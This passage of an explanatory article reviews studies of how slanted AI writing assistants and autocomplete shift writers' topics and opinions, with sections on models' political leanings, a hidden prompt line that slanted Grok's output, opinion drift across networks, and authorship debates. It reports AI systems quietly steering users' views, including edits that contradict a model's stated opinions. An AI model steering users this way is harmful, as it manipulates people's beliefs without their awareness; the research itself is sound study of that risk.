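**Biased scanning** would explain the shift through memory. While writing with slanted suggestions, a person thinks mostly about one side, so that side's arguments come to mind more easily when they answer the survey. The static-list comparison is some evidence against this explanation too, because reading a list should also make its arguments easier to recall. The explanation could still hold if people remember an argument better after developing it in writing than after reading it. If this is the main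 mechanism, the shift might fade as people forget the arguments.

People's low awareness of the influence does not rule out any of the three explanations. Even if dissonance requires people to notice a conflict, a writer can notice having written something uncomfortable without blaming the assistant for it.

Jakesch and colleagues also considered whether participants felt social pressure from the assistant, because people sometimes treat computers like people. Participants credited the assistant with expertise, but their comments gave little sign that they felt obliged to go along with it. The experiment had also presented it as a tool, without a name or personality.

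### People who accepted nothing

In the two 2026 experiments, 30.8 percent and 35.3 percent of the people with an assistant accepted none of its suggestions, according to Folhapress. Dolan reports that in the first experiment, even these people's attitudes shifted, which looks like an effect of seeing the suggestions.

Comparing people who refused every suggestion with people who wrote unaided gives weaker evidence than the main result, because participants chose for themselves whether to accept suggestions. Random assignment makes only the full groups, with and without an assistant, comparable. Those who refused every suggestion may have been more confident writers or had firmer opinions about testing, and either trait could be linked to different survey answers.

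The bias could make the shift in opinion look smaller or larger than it was. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same was true in 2026, people who accepted nothing probably started out further from the AI's side than the average participant, and a simple comparison would understate how far they moved. But some may have refused suggestions because they already supported testing and had plenty to say about it, and they would appear to have moved towards the AI when their opinions hadn't changed.

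Williams-Ceci also described the finding more cautiously than some headlines did. She told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions", so exposure "may be enough". But the average for the whole group could shift even if the participants who accepted no suggestions kept the same views. Earlier opinions, such as those collected for the second experiment, help because researchers can compare each person's views before and after. A better test would randomly disable the Tab key for some participants, so that they saw the suggestions but could not accept them.

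### Timing, guesswork and the choice of participants

In all three experiments, participants gave their opinions soon after they finished writing. The gap of several weeks in the second 2026 experiment came before the essay, so the experiment did not measure how long the change lasts. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their participants was probably temporary. Renato Vicente, a University of São Paulo researcher who was not involved in the 2026 work, told Folhapress that the work establishes only a short-term influence.

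Jakesch and colleagues reply that their experiment may also underestimate the effect, because participants used the assistant once, while people use real products for months or years. Repeated exposure might strengthen the effect, or people might get used to suggestions and stop reading them. Nobody has run an experiment long enough to find out.

Participants might also have guessed what the researchers wanted and answered accordingly. But in the 2023 survey, the main question did not come straight after the writing task, and only about 14 percent of participants suspected that the study was about the assistant's effect on opinions. The failure of the warnings is also some evidence against this explanation, because people who have just been told that an assistant is biased can guess that the researchers are interested in its influence, and would presumably try to show that they had resisted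 it.

A wish to be consistent is harder to rule out. Someone who has just written an essay in favour of testing may feel awkward about opposing it in a survey a few minutes later, even if their opinion hasn't changed. The unrelated questions in the 2026 survey make the link less obvious, but the essay is still fresh in the writer's memory. A survey some weeks later, apparently from different researchers, would be better evidence of a change in belief.

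All three experiments recruited people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. In the 2023 sample, about six in ten participants leaned liberal and 57 percent had at least a bachelor's degree. Paid participants writing for nobody in particular may care less about their essays than someone writing to a newspaper or a member of Congress, and might resist suggestions more if the text mattered to them. The effect was smaller but still clear among people who took four to six minutes over their posts, which suggests that more care reduces the influence without removing it. But participants chose how long to spend, so those who wrote slowly may have differed in other ways.

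Professional expertise doesn't guarantee resistance either. In Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, 50 specialists in working out cause and effect from data did an analysis with an AI agent, a program that does the work and discusses it with the user. At each of four decisions, the agent recommended one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip. The specialists chose the recommended option 86 percent of the time. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 percent mentioned the agent. An agent that argues for its recommendation is a much stronger influence than an autocomplete suggestion, so these percentages don't apply to autocomplete.

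### How far ordinary models lean

The most important limit is that the researchers deliberately biased the assistants. Jakesch and colleagues wanted to know what such a tool could do, and they acknowledge that most products will have weaker and less consistent biases. How much the experiments matter for everyday writing depends partly on what a model suggests without instructions to take a side.

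In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) asked eight models from late 2024 to write about 212 political issues, using requests that were based on those of real users and did not favour a side. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote mainly positive or mainly negative texts about 111 of the issues and mainly neutral ones about 69. Some of the leanings are uncontroversial, such as opposition to domestic violence, but others are controversial. On 17 of the 20 issues for which the researchers had data on American voters, the models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters.

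Two of the issues also appeared in the opinion experiments. Social media's effect on society was among the issues on which GPT-4o-mini was most consistently neutral, so an ordinary assistant might have had little effect on the 2023 participants' opinions. The models leaned against the death penalty, as did the biased assistant in the 2026 experiment. On a scale from -1 (complete opposition) to 1 (complete support), they scored about -0.5, while Democratic voters were almost evenly divided at -0.04.

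More recent models differ in how often they write one-sided texts. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) gave six models Swedish-language writing tasks on 107 policy proposals before Sweden's September 2026 election. OpenAI's model mostly wrote neutral texts on 77 of the proposals. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, mostly wrote one-sided texts in favour of 50, and the Chinese model DeepSeek did so for 38.

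Those counts probably overstate the models' own leanings. The researchers' example of a neutral request is to write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, and a model that complies will argue for the euro. The differences between models are more informative, because all six received the same requests. For example, Grok was clearly more favourable than the others to requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, and less favourable to a third legal gender. All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another.

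Both of these tests asked for whole texts, whereas a completion tool also works from the writer's own words. Trials for the 2023 experiment suggest that those words matter a great deal. Even a model instructed to take one side followed writers who argued strongly for the other, until the researchers added a second instruction. An ordinary completion tool would presumably do the same. Its own leaning would then matter most at the start of a text, or when the writer hasn't yet taken a position.

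However, models do not preserve a writer's opinion perfectly. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to improve people's social media posts while keeping their meaning. They then scored the opinion in each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and looked only at posts that stayed on the same side of the issue. The models still shifted the opinions in consistent directions. The shifts tended to be towards feminism, gun control and marijuana legalisation and against atheism and the death penalty, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*.

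A model's stated opinion correlated only moderately (0.41) with these changes. When asked directly, the models expressed favourable opinions of atheism, but their edits tended to move posts against it. A company that checks its model by asking for its views could therefore miss the slant in its edits.

Ordinary assistance can also exaggerate the view a writer already has. In the experiment by Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI wrote a paragraph from the writer's own rating, notes or draft, and the writer could edit the result. Other people rated the writers as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident, based on these paragraphs than based on ones the writers had written alone. Completions leave more of the writing to the writer than whole paragraphs do, so they may exaggerate less.

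A company's hidden prompt can also slant what a model writes. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the instructions behind a feature on the social network X that uses Grok to explain users' posts. Grok provided supporting context more often for posts against abortion than for posts in favor of abortion rights. The researchers removed the instructions one at a time and traced the imbalance to a single line, which told Grok to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. The line does not mention abortion, so people who read the prompt might not have predicted its effect.

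### Small shifts among many people

One serious reply to the objection that models' ordinary leanings are weak is that small changes could accumulate, because millions of people use the same few models and read what others have written with them. Naaman made this kind of argument to Science News, saying that to change the outcome of an election, "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". However, no experiment has connected autocomplete to voting, and a shift on a survey scale may not change how someone votes.

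Tsirtsis and colleagues worked out how this could happen in a mathematical model of a social network. Each person's opinion is a number from 0 to 1. At every step, it becomes a mixture of the person's original opinion and the average opinion they see in other people's posts:

new opinion = s × original opinion + (1 - s) × average opinion seen

Here s measures how stubborn the person is. The AI changes each post before others see it, pulling it towards a fixed point v:

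opinion seen = m × actual opinion + (1 - m) × v

Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, v is 0.8 and m is 0.9. The AI then makes a post at 0.5 look like 0.53, a change that few readers would notice. If people are easily influenced, with s at 0.2, the average opinion gradually rises to about 0.59, a shift nearly three times as large. If s is 0.5, opinions settle at about 0.53, roughly the same shift as in a single post.

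Simulations by Tsirtsis and colleagues on real network data also showed that small biases can grow as they spread. The calculation above assumes that the AI alters every post in the same direction. In practice, people type many posts unaided and use models with different biases, which would weaken the effect.

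## Why do writers not notice, and how does the influence reach words they type themselves?

People who wrote about social media with an opinionated assistant typed most of their sentences themselves, and only a minority said the assistant had influenced their argument. Bhat and colleagues reused the task to study what happens while people write. They interviewed 19 new participants who had just written with an assistant that was either favourable to social media or critical of it, and analysed the logs of the 2023 experiment.

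In each 30-to-45-minute interview, the interviewer paused a replay of the writing session to ask what the writer had been thinking at that moment. This is better than asking writers to explain themselves from memory alone. But the interview guide told interviewers to have writers compare a sentence with the suggestion before it, and to ask whether the suggestion had inspired the sentence. Some writers may therefore have seen a connection during the replay that had not influenced what they wrote.

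### One writer's session

One of the paper's participants, P7, went through all three steps of reactive writing, the habit of composing by responding to suggestions. P7 started with their own idea that social media helps people with particular interests find each other, such as those who share a hobby or enjoy philosophical debates. As P7 began typing, the assistant suggested whole sentences expressing roughly the same idea, and P7 turned to reading them.

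Bhat and colleagues call this step attention capture. Suggestions appear when a writer pauses, which is also when the writer is likely to be working out the next sentence. Another participant, a trained writer, described stopping to compose a thought and finding a sentence already there: "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." The participant began typing fast enough to stop suggestions from appearing.

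P7 then accepted sentences that P7 would not have written, because they did not contradict what P7 was going to say. Bhat and colleagues call this step of deciding what to keep "agreement-governed inclusion", and P7's standard for agreement was low. Other participants used a similar standard. One explained that reading a sentence and deciding whether they agreed took less effort than thinking of one. Another admired the prose so much that they took the assistant for someone who had researched the topic. Two participants eventually accepted suggestions without reading them to the end.

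The last step is personalisation. P7 deleted "overall" from the suggested sentence "overall, social media is good for society" because they weren't sure that the good outweighed the bad. The remaining sentence was unqualified and gave readers no sign of this doubt. P7 also found the accepted sentences generic and added personal experience to explain how social media connects people. P7 typed those words and the experience was real, but it supported a claim that the assistant had supplied.

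When the interviewer asked about influence, P7 didn't think there had been any, "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions".

P7 started out with a favourable view, so this session shows a change in how the essay developed more than a change of mind. Another participant's session is more striking. P15 had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because, in P15's words, they "weren't wrong".

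Bhat and colleagues argue that suggestions replace the question "What do I think about this?" with "Do I agree with this suggestion?" The second question is easier, and a writer who answers it honestly every time can still end up with a different essay from the one they would have written without suggestions.

### Ideas from rejected suggestions

Two of the 19 participants disliked the assistant's suggestions and wrote against them. They kept their own opinion, but the suggestions determined which point they argued about.

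*Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* documents this more closely. Its 14 participants, students and recent graduates in India, thought aloud while reviewing films and later discussed a recording of the session. One participant rejected a suggested clause praising a film's writing and typed that the writing "was weird". They explained afterwards that they had seen writing mentioned and thought they might as well cover it. Another had typed "The protagonists" when the software suggested "were different from each other". They typed the characters' names instead, then described at some length how different the two were. They said they would probably have given a general description without the suggestion.

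Suggestions also affected the order in which people made their points. One reviewer meant to open with a plot summary, believing that a review shouldn't begin with a verdict. The software suggested calling the film one of the worst ever. The reviewer disagreed, typed that it was pretty good, and only later noticed that the review began with a verdict.

Writers easily overlook such borrowings, because rejecting a suggestion feels like the end of the matter.

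In the same experiment, the researchers never saw a writer abandon an idea they had already formed in favour of a suggested one. Writers did give up their own wording, as when someone who had written "warm and funny" switched to "funny and heartwarming". One reviewer deliberately typed out a point they already had in mind because they didn't want any influence on it. With only 14 people, the experiment can't establish how often ideas survive, but the result fits the stories and reviews described earlier, in which suggestions had the most effect where writers were undecided. Timing therefore matters, because a suggestion can supply an idea if the writer doesn't have one yet, but may only change the phrasing if it appears later.

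### How much text people accepted, and how little time they saved

For the log analysis, Bhat and colleagues removed incomplete and unusual sessions from the 2023 data, leaving 1,291 sessions, 462 of them by people who wrote unaided. Writers with an assistant took 31 percent of their text from its suggestions on average. The median writer among them accepted 28 words of a 112-word essay, or 25 percent. These writers did not rely on suggestions unusually heavily, since in the other experiments that offered phrases or longer completions, suggestions supplied between about a quarter and a half of the text.

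People with an assistant saved much less time than the amount of text they accepted would suggest. They took about 249 seconds on average, compared with 269 for people without one, a saving of 7.5 percent.

Writers who expect to save a quarter of the work save less than a tenth of the time, and reading the suggestions probably uses up much of the difference. Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds per session, and they disappeared whenever the writer resumed typing. People also pause when they write alone, so the researchers calculated how long suggestions would have been on screen in the unaided sessions and got 72 seconds. They treat the remaining 37 to 42 seconds as the least time that writers spent evaluating suggestions. That minimum may be a little too high, because the assistant revealed its text letter by letter and inserted one word per key press, so writers may have spent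 some of those seconds waiting or pressing Tab.

Buschek and colleagues recorded a similar change in their email experiment. They used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that infers a person's mode of working from the sequence of their actions, and identified nine patterns. These ranged from bursts of typing with no attention to suggestions, through occasional use, to accepting several in a row. Focused typing made up about 80 percent of keyboard actions without suggestions and about 50 percent with them.

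Part of that drop comes from how the researchers counted. They recorded a dismissal whenever a list of suggestions vanished because the writer kept typing, whether or not the writer had looked at the list. The more useful finding is that the same person moved between patterns within a single email. People therefore probably slip into and out of reactive writing, and someone who ignores suggestions for most of a message may still rely on them when stuck.

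### Did the suggestions supply the topics?

To measure borrowed ideas in the logs, Bhat and colleagues made a list of 20 topics, such as "privacy" and "loneliness and isolation". They used a language model to generate topics for a sample of sentences, grouped the results with clustering software, and merged and split the groups by hand. They then used a newer model to label each burst of writing and each suggestion with these topics.

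Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds of writing about it by 3.97. When the researchers counted only text that people had typed themselves, the multiplier was 1.65. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so multiplying the odds by 3.97 doesn't make something about four times as likely. Suppose 20 percent of people would write about loneliness without seeing a suggestion on it. The odds are then 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 3.97 gives odds of about 1, or a 50 percent chance. Multiplying by 1.65 gives about 0.41, or a 29 percent chance.

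An assistant's suggestions depend on what the writer has already typed. A writer might decide alone to write about loneliness, type "Many teenagers feel lonely" and pause. The assistant then suggests something about isolation, which the writer ignores. The session now contains a suggestion about loneliness and a sentence about it, although the suggestion contributed nothing. Because the analysis adds up each whole session, it treats this writer the same as one who took the idea from the screen.

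Session length creates another false link, because people who write more tend to cover more topics and also pause more often and see more suggestions. The logs record when everything happened, so the researchers could have counted only the suggestions that appeared before a writer first mentioned a topic, but they did not report doing this.

Even an accurate figure for self-typed text would not isolate the effect of rejected suggestions. P7's account of a personal experience counts as self-typed, but P7 wrote it to support a suggested sentence they had accepted. The odds ratio of 1.65 mixes elaborations like this with ideas taken from suggestions that writers declined.

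The random assignment of assistants provides much stronger evidence. The three groups should have started with about the same ideas, so what writers already had in mind can't explain why the groups wrote about different things. Compared with people who wrote alone, those with the favourable assistant gave more space to global connections and to friends and family, while those with the critical assistant gave more to addiction, bullying and loneliness.

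Addiction and distraction made up 18.6 percent of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5 percent of the text in that group's essays. The writers had typed roughly half of that text themselves.

The comparison between groups covers whole essays, though, including the suggestions writers accepted. For the text people typed themselves, Bhat and colleagues report a correlation across the 20 topics and two assistants. How often an assistant suggested a topic explained 51 percent of the variation in how much people typed about it, compared with 85 percent for the full essays. Some of this correlation would exist even if the assistants had no influence, because a popular subject such as keeping in touch with friends will be common both in a model's suggestions and in people's own writing. A better test would compare the self-typed text of the three randomly assigned groups, topic by topic.

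The assistants may also have changed writers' topics first and their opinions as a result, or the reverse. The researchers gave the assistants opposite opinions, not different topics, and someone who comes to think that social media is harmful will naturally write about addiction, whether or not a suggestion mentioned it. Testing two assistants that took the same side but raised different arguments could separate these possibilities.

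Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is "not strictly causal". The random assignment establishes that the assistants changed what the essays were about, and the film reviewers' accounts make it very plausible that some of this change came through words people typed themselves. The size of that share is much less certain, and the 1.65 probably overestimates the suggestions' effect.

### Why rejecting suggestions feels like control

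The interviewed writers were right that they could reject or change any sentence, but they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant would show them.

Suppose a writer would agree with five arguments in favour of social media and five against it, if they came to mind. An assistant critical of social media suggests only the five against. The writer considers each one fairly, accepts three and adds examples from their own life. The essay comes out critical, although the writer believes everything in it and nobody pressured them. One participant, P2, could see on the replay that they had moved away from a neutral position. This didn't bother P2, who felt they could always have taken the text back.

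Bhat and colleagues compare this to agenda-setting, a theory from media research that news coverage influences which issues people think about more than it influences what they conclude. The comparison explains well why being able to reject suggestions protects writers so little. It fits less well in other respects, because agenda-setting research asks which issues the public considers important, whereas this experiment only measured what people put in one short essay. The assistants also shifted people's opinions, which goes beyond setting an agenda.

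Being able to reject suggestions easily may strengthen writers' feeling of control. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) describes a tool that offered suggestions both on request and unprompted. The researchers expected the unprompted ones to make people feel less ownership of their text, but found no decline. They propose that people feel freer to discard a suggestion when they haven't put effort into requesting it. They also offer another explanation, that both kinds of suggestion appeared in the same place and users often couldn't tell them apart.

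One participant in that study liked help with phrasing but felt that "my territory was invaded" when the tool offered ideas for the content. Three of Bhat and colleagues' 19 interviewees also found the assistant mainly intrusive. One disagreed with its opinion, one found it unoriginal and one disliked its style. The influence is easier to notice when an assistant suits the writer poorly, so the writers who are happiest with their assistant may have the most reason to be careful.

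### What writers do notice

Writers do notice some influence. When asked after the emails in Buschek and colleagues' experiment, participants agreed in 49 percent of answers that the suggestions had influenced the wording and in 41 percent that they had influenced the content. But native speakers typically denied using words or phrases that they would not have used on their own, and non-native speakers were typically neutral on this. Both groups typically agreed that they were the author of the email. People seem willing to admit some general influence while regarding the particular words as their own.

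The more suggestions people accepted, the less they felt like the author, although the correlation was modest (-0.28). Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a larger experiment, *Supporting Without Taking Over*, in which the completions had no deliberate slant. They had 401 people write either a thank-you letter or a reflection on what they were grateful for. About half had inline completions from GPT-4o, and the rest had an assistant that asked questions to prompt their thinking. Those offered completions accepted an average of 12 percent of them when writing letters and 18 percent when writing reflections. People who accepted more gave themselves less credit for the text relative to the AI (a correlation of -0.43) and felt less in control (-0.29).

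These correlations don't show that accepting text causes the feeling, since people who care less about a piece of writing may accept more suggestions. But they suggest that writers judge the software's contribution by how much of its text they accepted. By that measure, P7 was right to feel uninfluenced after turning some suggestions down. The film reviewer who rejected a phrase but wrote about its subject would also have had no influence to report.

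A few people do distinguish between using the suggested text and being influenced by it. One of Bui and colleagues' participants mostly hadn't taken the suggested text, "but it spurred my thought process". When asked what they liked and disliked, 40 percent of the participants who got completions mentioned getting ideas. Thirteen percent said the suggestions had interrupted their train of thought, about twice the proportion among those who got questions. One person who was interrupted described having something in mind and then, "boom", reading what the AI was writing.

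Bhat and colleagues studied only opinionated assistants. Judging by these comments, ordinary completions can also capture attention and start ideas. But nobody in the gratitude experiment wrote without AI, so it can't show whether completions changed what people were grateful for.

Writers also worry about influence when they think about it in the abstract. For *It Felt a Bit Eerie*, Yin, Chiang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 48 people who had tried three versions of an AI editor that added comments and proposed replacement text. One version did this only when asked, and the other two did it while the person was still writing. Some participants welcomed the new ideas, particularly when they were stuck. Others feared losing their own voice and arguments. One thought that if they took up the first comment, their thinking would follow it, which is close to what Bhat and colleagues describe.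 Another worried that the AI could have too much influence on an argument that was supposed to be their own.

The form of the help may explain why these writers were more alert than P7. A comment in the margin is plainly somebody else's opinion, whereas a completion reads like part of the writer's own sentence, and the writer first checks whether it fits. The interviews also asked people to compare three versions of the tool, so they had to think about how it behaved, which few people do with their email program.

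The purpose of the text also seems to matter. In the gratitude experiment, 10 percent of participants who received completions raised concerns about authenticity or voice. One found the suggestions "fake and inauthentic" in a letter that ought to be sincere. The same writer may not object to such suggestions in a note to a landlord.

### What writers remember a week later

Someone who notices a borrowed idea at the time may still forget later where it came from. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then write a sentence about each solution. A chatbot helped with some of the ideas and some of the sentences. About a week later, participants saw the sentences again, mixed with others they had never worked on, and had to say where each idea and each sentence had come from.

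People were worst at naming the source of an idea when it came from the chatbot and they had written the sentence themselves. Their odds of naming it correctly were 95 percent lower than when they had come up with the idea and written the sentence alone. If they were right 95 percent of the time about their unaided work (an invented figure), that drop would leave them right about half the time. When the idea was their own and the chatbot had helped with the sentence, the odds were 86 percent lower. People also overestimated how well they had done.

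A standard theory of memory explains why mixed work is so confusing. It holds that people don't store an idea's source with the idea, but infer it later from whatever details they remember, including the effort of thinking. Someone who has put a chatbot's idea into their own words remembers working on it, and can easily mistake that for a memory of having thought of it.

P7 did the same kind of work when adding personal experience to the assistant's claim. It might be even harder to remember which words came from inline completions. Participants in Zindulka and colleagues' experiment used a chatbot in a separate panel, so they could at least remember asking it for help. Writers don't ask for inline completions, and no similar experiment has tested how well they remember where those words came from.

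## Does accepting completions make a text machine-authored?

A writer who remembered every accepted word would still have to decide whether those words made the text partly the machine's. People disagree about this largely because they use different tests of authorship, which can give different results for the same text.

Under the production test, a word belongs to whoever or whatever produced it, so if a writer taps the suggestion "tomorrow", the word is the machine's. Under the choice test, the word is the writer's, because the writer could have ignored the suggestion. The difference test compares the finished text with what the writer would have written without the system. Under the answerability test, the text belongs to the person who must explain what it means if a reader asks, and take the blame if it is false.

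*Engaging the many-hands problem of generative-AI outputs* (Khosrowi, Finn and Clark, 2024) illustrates the difference test with two people who help a painter. Jake hands over the brushes. Without him the painting would look the same, because the painter or somebody else would fetch them. Jerome suggests a composition and the right brush for a certain texture, and without him the painting would look different. Jerome therefore has a much better claim to some of the credit, though he only made suggestions.

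### Three texts

In these invented examples, a person first texts a friend "See you tomorrow at the station". They have the whole sentence in mind before they type "See", then tap the other five words in the suggestion bar.

Next, someone is finishing a 60-word email to a client. In an example from the South African technology site Stuff, typing "Let" brings up "Let me know if you have any questions" in grey. The writer presses Tab to accept the other seven words.

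Last, suppose someone writes a 112-word opinion piece about social media, and 28 of those words are accepted completions (the median figures from Bhat and colleagues' logs). The writer had no particular argument in mind until the assistant suggested that social media makes people lonely. The writer agreed, accepted the 28 words making that point and typed the other 84 about a lonely cousin. Some of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed described something similar. One said they wouldn't have thought of misinformation or hate speech by themselves.

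| Test | Text message | Closing phrase | Opinion piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produced the words? | The system, 5 of 6 | The system, 7 of 60 | The system, 28 of 112 |
| Who chose them? | The writer | The writer | The writer, but the system proposed the argument |
| Would the text have differed? | No | Perhaps slightly | Probably, in its main argument |
| Who answers for it? | The writer | The writer | The writer |

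The text message is easily the most machine-made of the three when measured by production, with 83 percent of its words accepted from the system, but the least when measured by difference. The system probably changed the opinion piece most, even though a much smaller share of its words were accepted.

The email falls in between. Without the suggestion, the writer might have typed the same sentence, chosen another stock phrase or stopped a line earlier. They might also have written something more specific, as the unaided writers in Buschek and colleagues' experiment did when they mentioned a recent phone call.

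Under the choice test, all three texts count as the writer's, but the case is weaker for the opinion piece because its writer decided whether to keep the loneliness argument without comparing it to any other.

Under the answerability test, the writer is responsible every time. If the friend waits at the station and nobody comes, it is no excuse that the keyboard suggested "tomorrow". The closing phrase is an offer, and a client who replies with a question can expect an answer, whether or not the sender typed the phrase. This is a good reason to hold writers to what they send. But because the result doesn't depend on what the system contributed, the test can't measure the system's influence.

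### Why a count of accepted words misleads

A count of accepted words shows that the sender saved some typing, but it overstates the system's influence on the text message because the sender would have written all five words anyway.

The count wouldn't reveal a real change either. Suppose the sender had meant to write "at the north entrance" but tapped "station" because it was on the screen. The system still supplied five of the six words, but the friend gets less information. People who wrote captions in a study by Arnold and colleagues seem to have left out details in this way.

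The count understates the influence in the opinion piece because it omits the words the writer typed in response to the suggestion. The cousin's story, like the personal experience P7 added in Bhat and colleagues' interviews, supports an argument the system supplied. Without that argument, the writer might have told a different story or defended social media.

In Bhat and colleagues' logs, essays contained 4.43 more words about a topic for each additional suggestion the writer saw on it, and the writer had typed 1.95 of those words themselves. If the suggestions caused the whole increase, a count of accepted words would miss 44 percent of their effect. The true figure is unknown because the assistant also made suggestions about topics that writers had already raised.

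Considering an argument and agreeing with it gives a writer a reason to stand behind it, but doesn't change where it came from. Some people might say that agreeing makes the argument the writer's own. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which proposes standards for AI-assisted research in information theory, rejects this reasoning for mathematical proofs. If an AI supplies a key step and the researchers check it, they can vouch for the proof, but "Human verification does not change the origin of the argument." The same distinction applies to opinions, even though they aren't proofs.

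More sophisticated measures also have problems. One method credits people according to how much their instructions to an AI help a language model predict the finished text. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (2026) tested this on news articles and scientific abstracts and found that a few meaningless strings of characters could get more credit than an article's key ideas, because the score depends on how hard the text is to predict, not on what it means. In the opinion piece, the cousin's name would probably count for more than the argument, since loneliness is a familiar complaint about social media.

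*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) takes a more promising approach. It criticises methods that only trace who wrote each passage, and instead traces how a person and an AI each shaped the work's goals during their conversation. According to its abstract, the researchers applied this approach to 638 logs of real collaborations. As *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) summarises the findings, the AI seemed to have little influence on the overall direction but more on smaller decisions, which users did not always recognise.

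That division may not hold for completions. People usually start a chatbot conversation by saying what they want, which sets the direction and leaves a record of it. A writer using inline completions never states a goal to the software, so the log has no starting point for measuring a change. And in the opinion piece, the assistant supplied the overall direction.

### The writer as author

In *Authorship and ChatGPT*, Van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024) argue that only someone who can mean what a text says can be its author. On their view, an author writes intentionally, knows what the text is about and uses their own words. Readers can ask an author to explain a sentence, and can praise or blame them for it. They conclude that ChatGPT is not an author, however good its essays are, because it has no beliefs or intentions, cannot promise or assert anything and cannot take responsibility.

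Van Woudenberg and colleagues count someone who dictates a letter to a secretary as its author, even if that person only tells the secretary roughly what to say. Tapping "tomorrow" leaves far less to the helper. Their view also explains how people treat everyday messages. The friend at the station will complain to the sender and has no reason to care who or what produced the words.

If authors must use their own words, then choosing the words and taking responsibility for them is not enough to make someone an author. Van Woudenberg and colleagues take this requirement from Bonaventure, a 13th-century theologian who distinguished authors from compilers. On this view, someone who compiles passages from other people's texts is not an author, even though they choose every passage and can answer for the result.

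Bonaventure also had a category for exegetes, who add their own words to the words of others. This category fits the opinion piece rather well, since most of what the writer typed elaborates on a claim from elsewhere. But medieval exegetes and their readers knew which words came from the other text.

Levy (2024), in *AI Authorship*, questions the other half of the position, arguing that authorship doesn't require responsibility, at least in the sciences. Scientists already share authorship with colleagues whose part of the work they couldn't defend in detail. Levy considers one alternative, that authors should answer only for their own contributions. This works for a research team, where someone can answer for each part, but it would leave nobody to answer for the 28 accepted words in the opinion piece. That is a good reason to hold the writer responsible for the whole text.

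### Borrowed language

A professor of English at the University of Pittsburgh argues in Stuff that nobody's language is entirely their own. People absorb it over a lifetime from millions of sources, including teachers, friends and favourite novelists. Writing technology has also changed how people express themselves since the quill pen, so on this view there was never a clear line between human expression and text produced with a machine.

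This argument works best for the closing phrase. Someone who types "Let me know if you have any questions" by hand has copied it from other people's emails, just as the model did. Linguists call expressions such as "See you soon" phatic because they maintain a social connection more than they convey information. It makes little sense to ask who the author of such a phrase is, whether or not software suggested it.

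The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel raise a more radical doubt about whether authorship should be based on a mind behind the text. As van Woudenberg and colleagues describe it, the two philosophers object that this view relies on a misguided contrast between appearance and reality, which people can use to justify unequal power. Van Woudenberg and colleagues reply that the contrast can be sound even if some people misuse it, and that one can deny ChatGPT's authorship without accepting the metaphysics that Coeckelbergh and Gunkel reject.

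Even without a clear line, some kinds of borrowing differ from others. Each person draws on a different mixture of sources, while a completion tool tends to offer many people the same phrase. The Pittsburgh professor recognises this and quotes the essayist Sam Kriss's complaint that increasingly "one uncredited author turns out essentially everything". Kriss was writing about whole texts by AI, so his complaint is exaggerated when applied to completions, but it shows why someone can accept that all language is borrowed and still care where a phrase came from.

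The argument is also much weaker for ideas than for common phrases. A columnist who got an article's main argument from a friend would often mention the friend, even though the friend presumably picked up parts of it elsewhere.

### Shared authorship

Khosrowi and colleagues think it is usually a mistake to look for a single creator of something made with generative AI. They regard it as the work of a collective that can include the user, the system and the people whose work is in the training data. Each deserves credit according to the nature and significance of their contribution. A tool such as a pencil isn't part of the collective, because it scores poorly on the relevant criteria.

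One of these criteria is control, which Khosrowi and colleagues define as the power to make the result one way instead of another. People can have control without using it. Someone who gets the picture they want on the first attempt still has control if they would have corrected a wrong one. The person texting a friend has control too, because they would have noticed and rejected "Friday".

A writer can also have more control over form than over content. The writer of the opinion piece would have fixed a clumsy sentence, so they controlled the form. They had less control over the content because they had no argument of their own to compare with the suggestion. The two people in Bhat and colleagues' interviews who began accepting sentences without reading them to the end gave up some control over form as well.

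This approach has the advantage of treating the three texts differently. The system deserves almost no credit for the text message, a little for the closing phrase, and a substantial share for the opinion piece. Khosrowi and colleagues developed the approach mainly for image generators and considered only what a system produces before the user changes it, so applying it to completions goes beyond their claims.

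In practice, credit is hard to work out because nobody can observe what the writer would have written alone. It also depends on how similar two texts must be to count as the same. Most accepted phrases probably make a difference if every word has to match, but few do if only the main argument has to. Khosrowi and colleagues acknowledge both problems and point out that courts routinely judge what would have happened if people had acted differently. But courts do this for a small number of serious disputes, and nobody could do it for every email.

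There is also the moral objection that sharing authorship with software seems to mean sharing responsibility with something that can't apologise or make amends. *When No One Owns the Judgment* argues that even a complete record of who contributed what can't determine who is responsible when an AI-influenced judgment causes harm, or whether the person should get less professional credit. Those questions depend on the obligations and norms of the setting.

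Khosrowi and colleagues give a partial answer by holding developers responsible for a system's general tendencies. If a company sets its assistant to criticise social media, the company is responsible for that slant across everybody's essays, while each writer remains responsible for their own.

Separating credit for an idea from responsibility for a text makes the positions conflict less. The writer is responsible for all three texts, and none should be called machine-authored, even the message in which the system supplied five of the six words. But in the opinion piece, the writer can't fairly claim to have come up with the main argument.

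### Whom people credit

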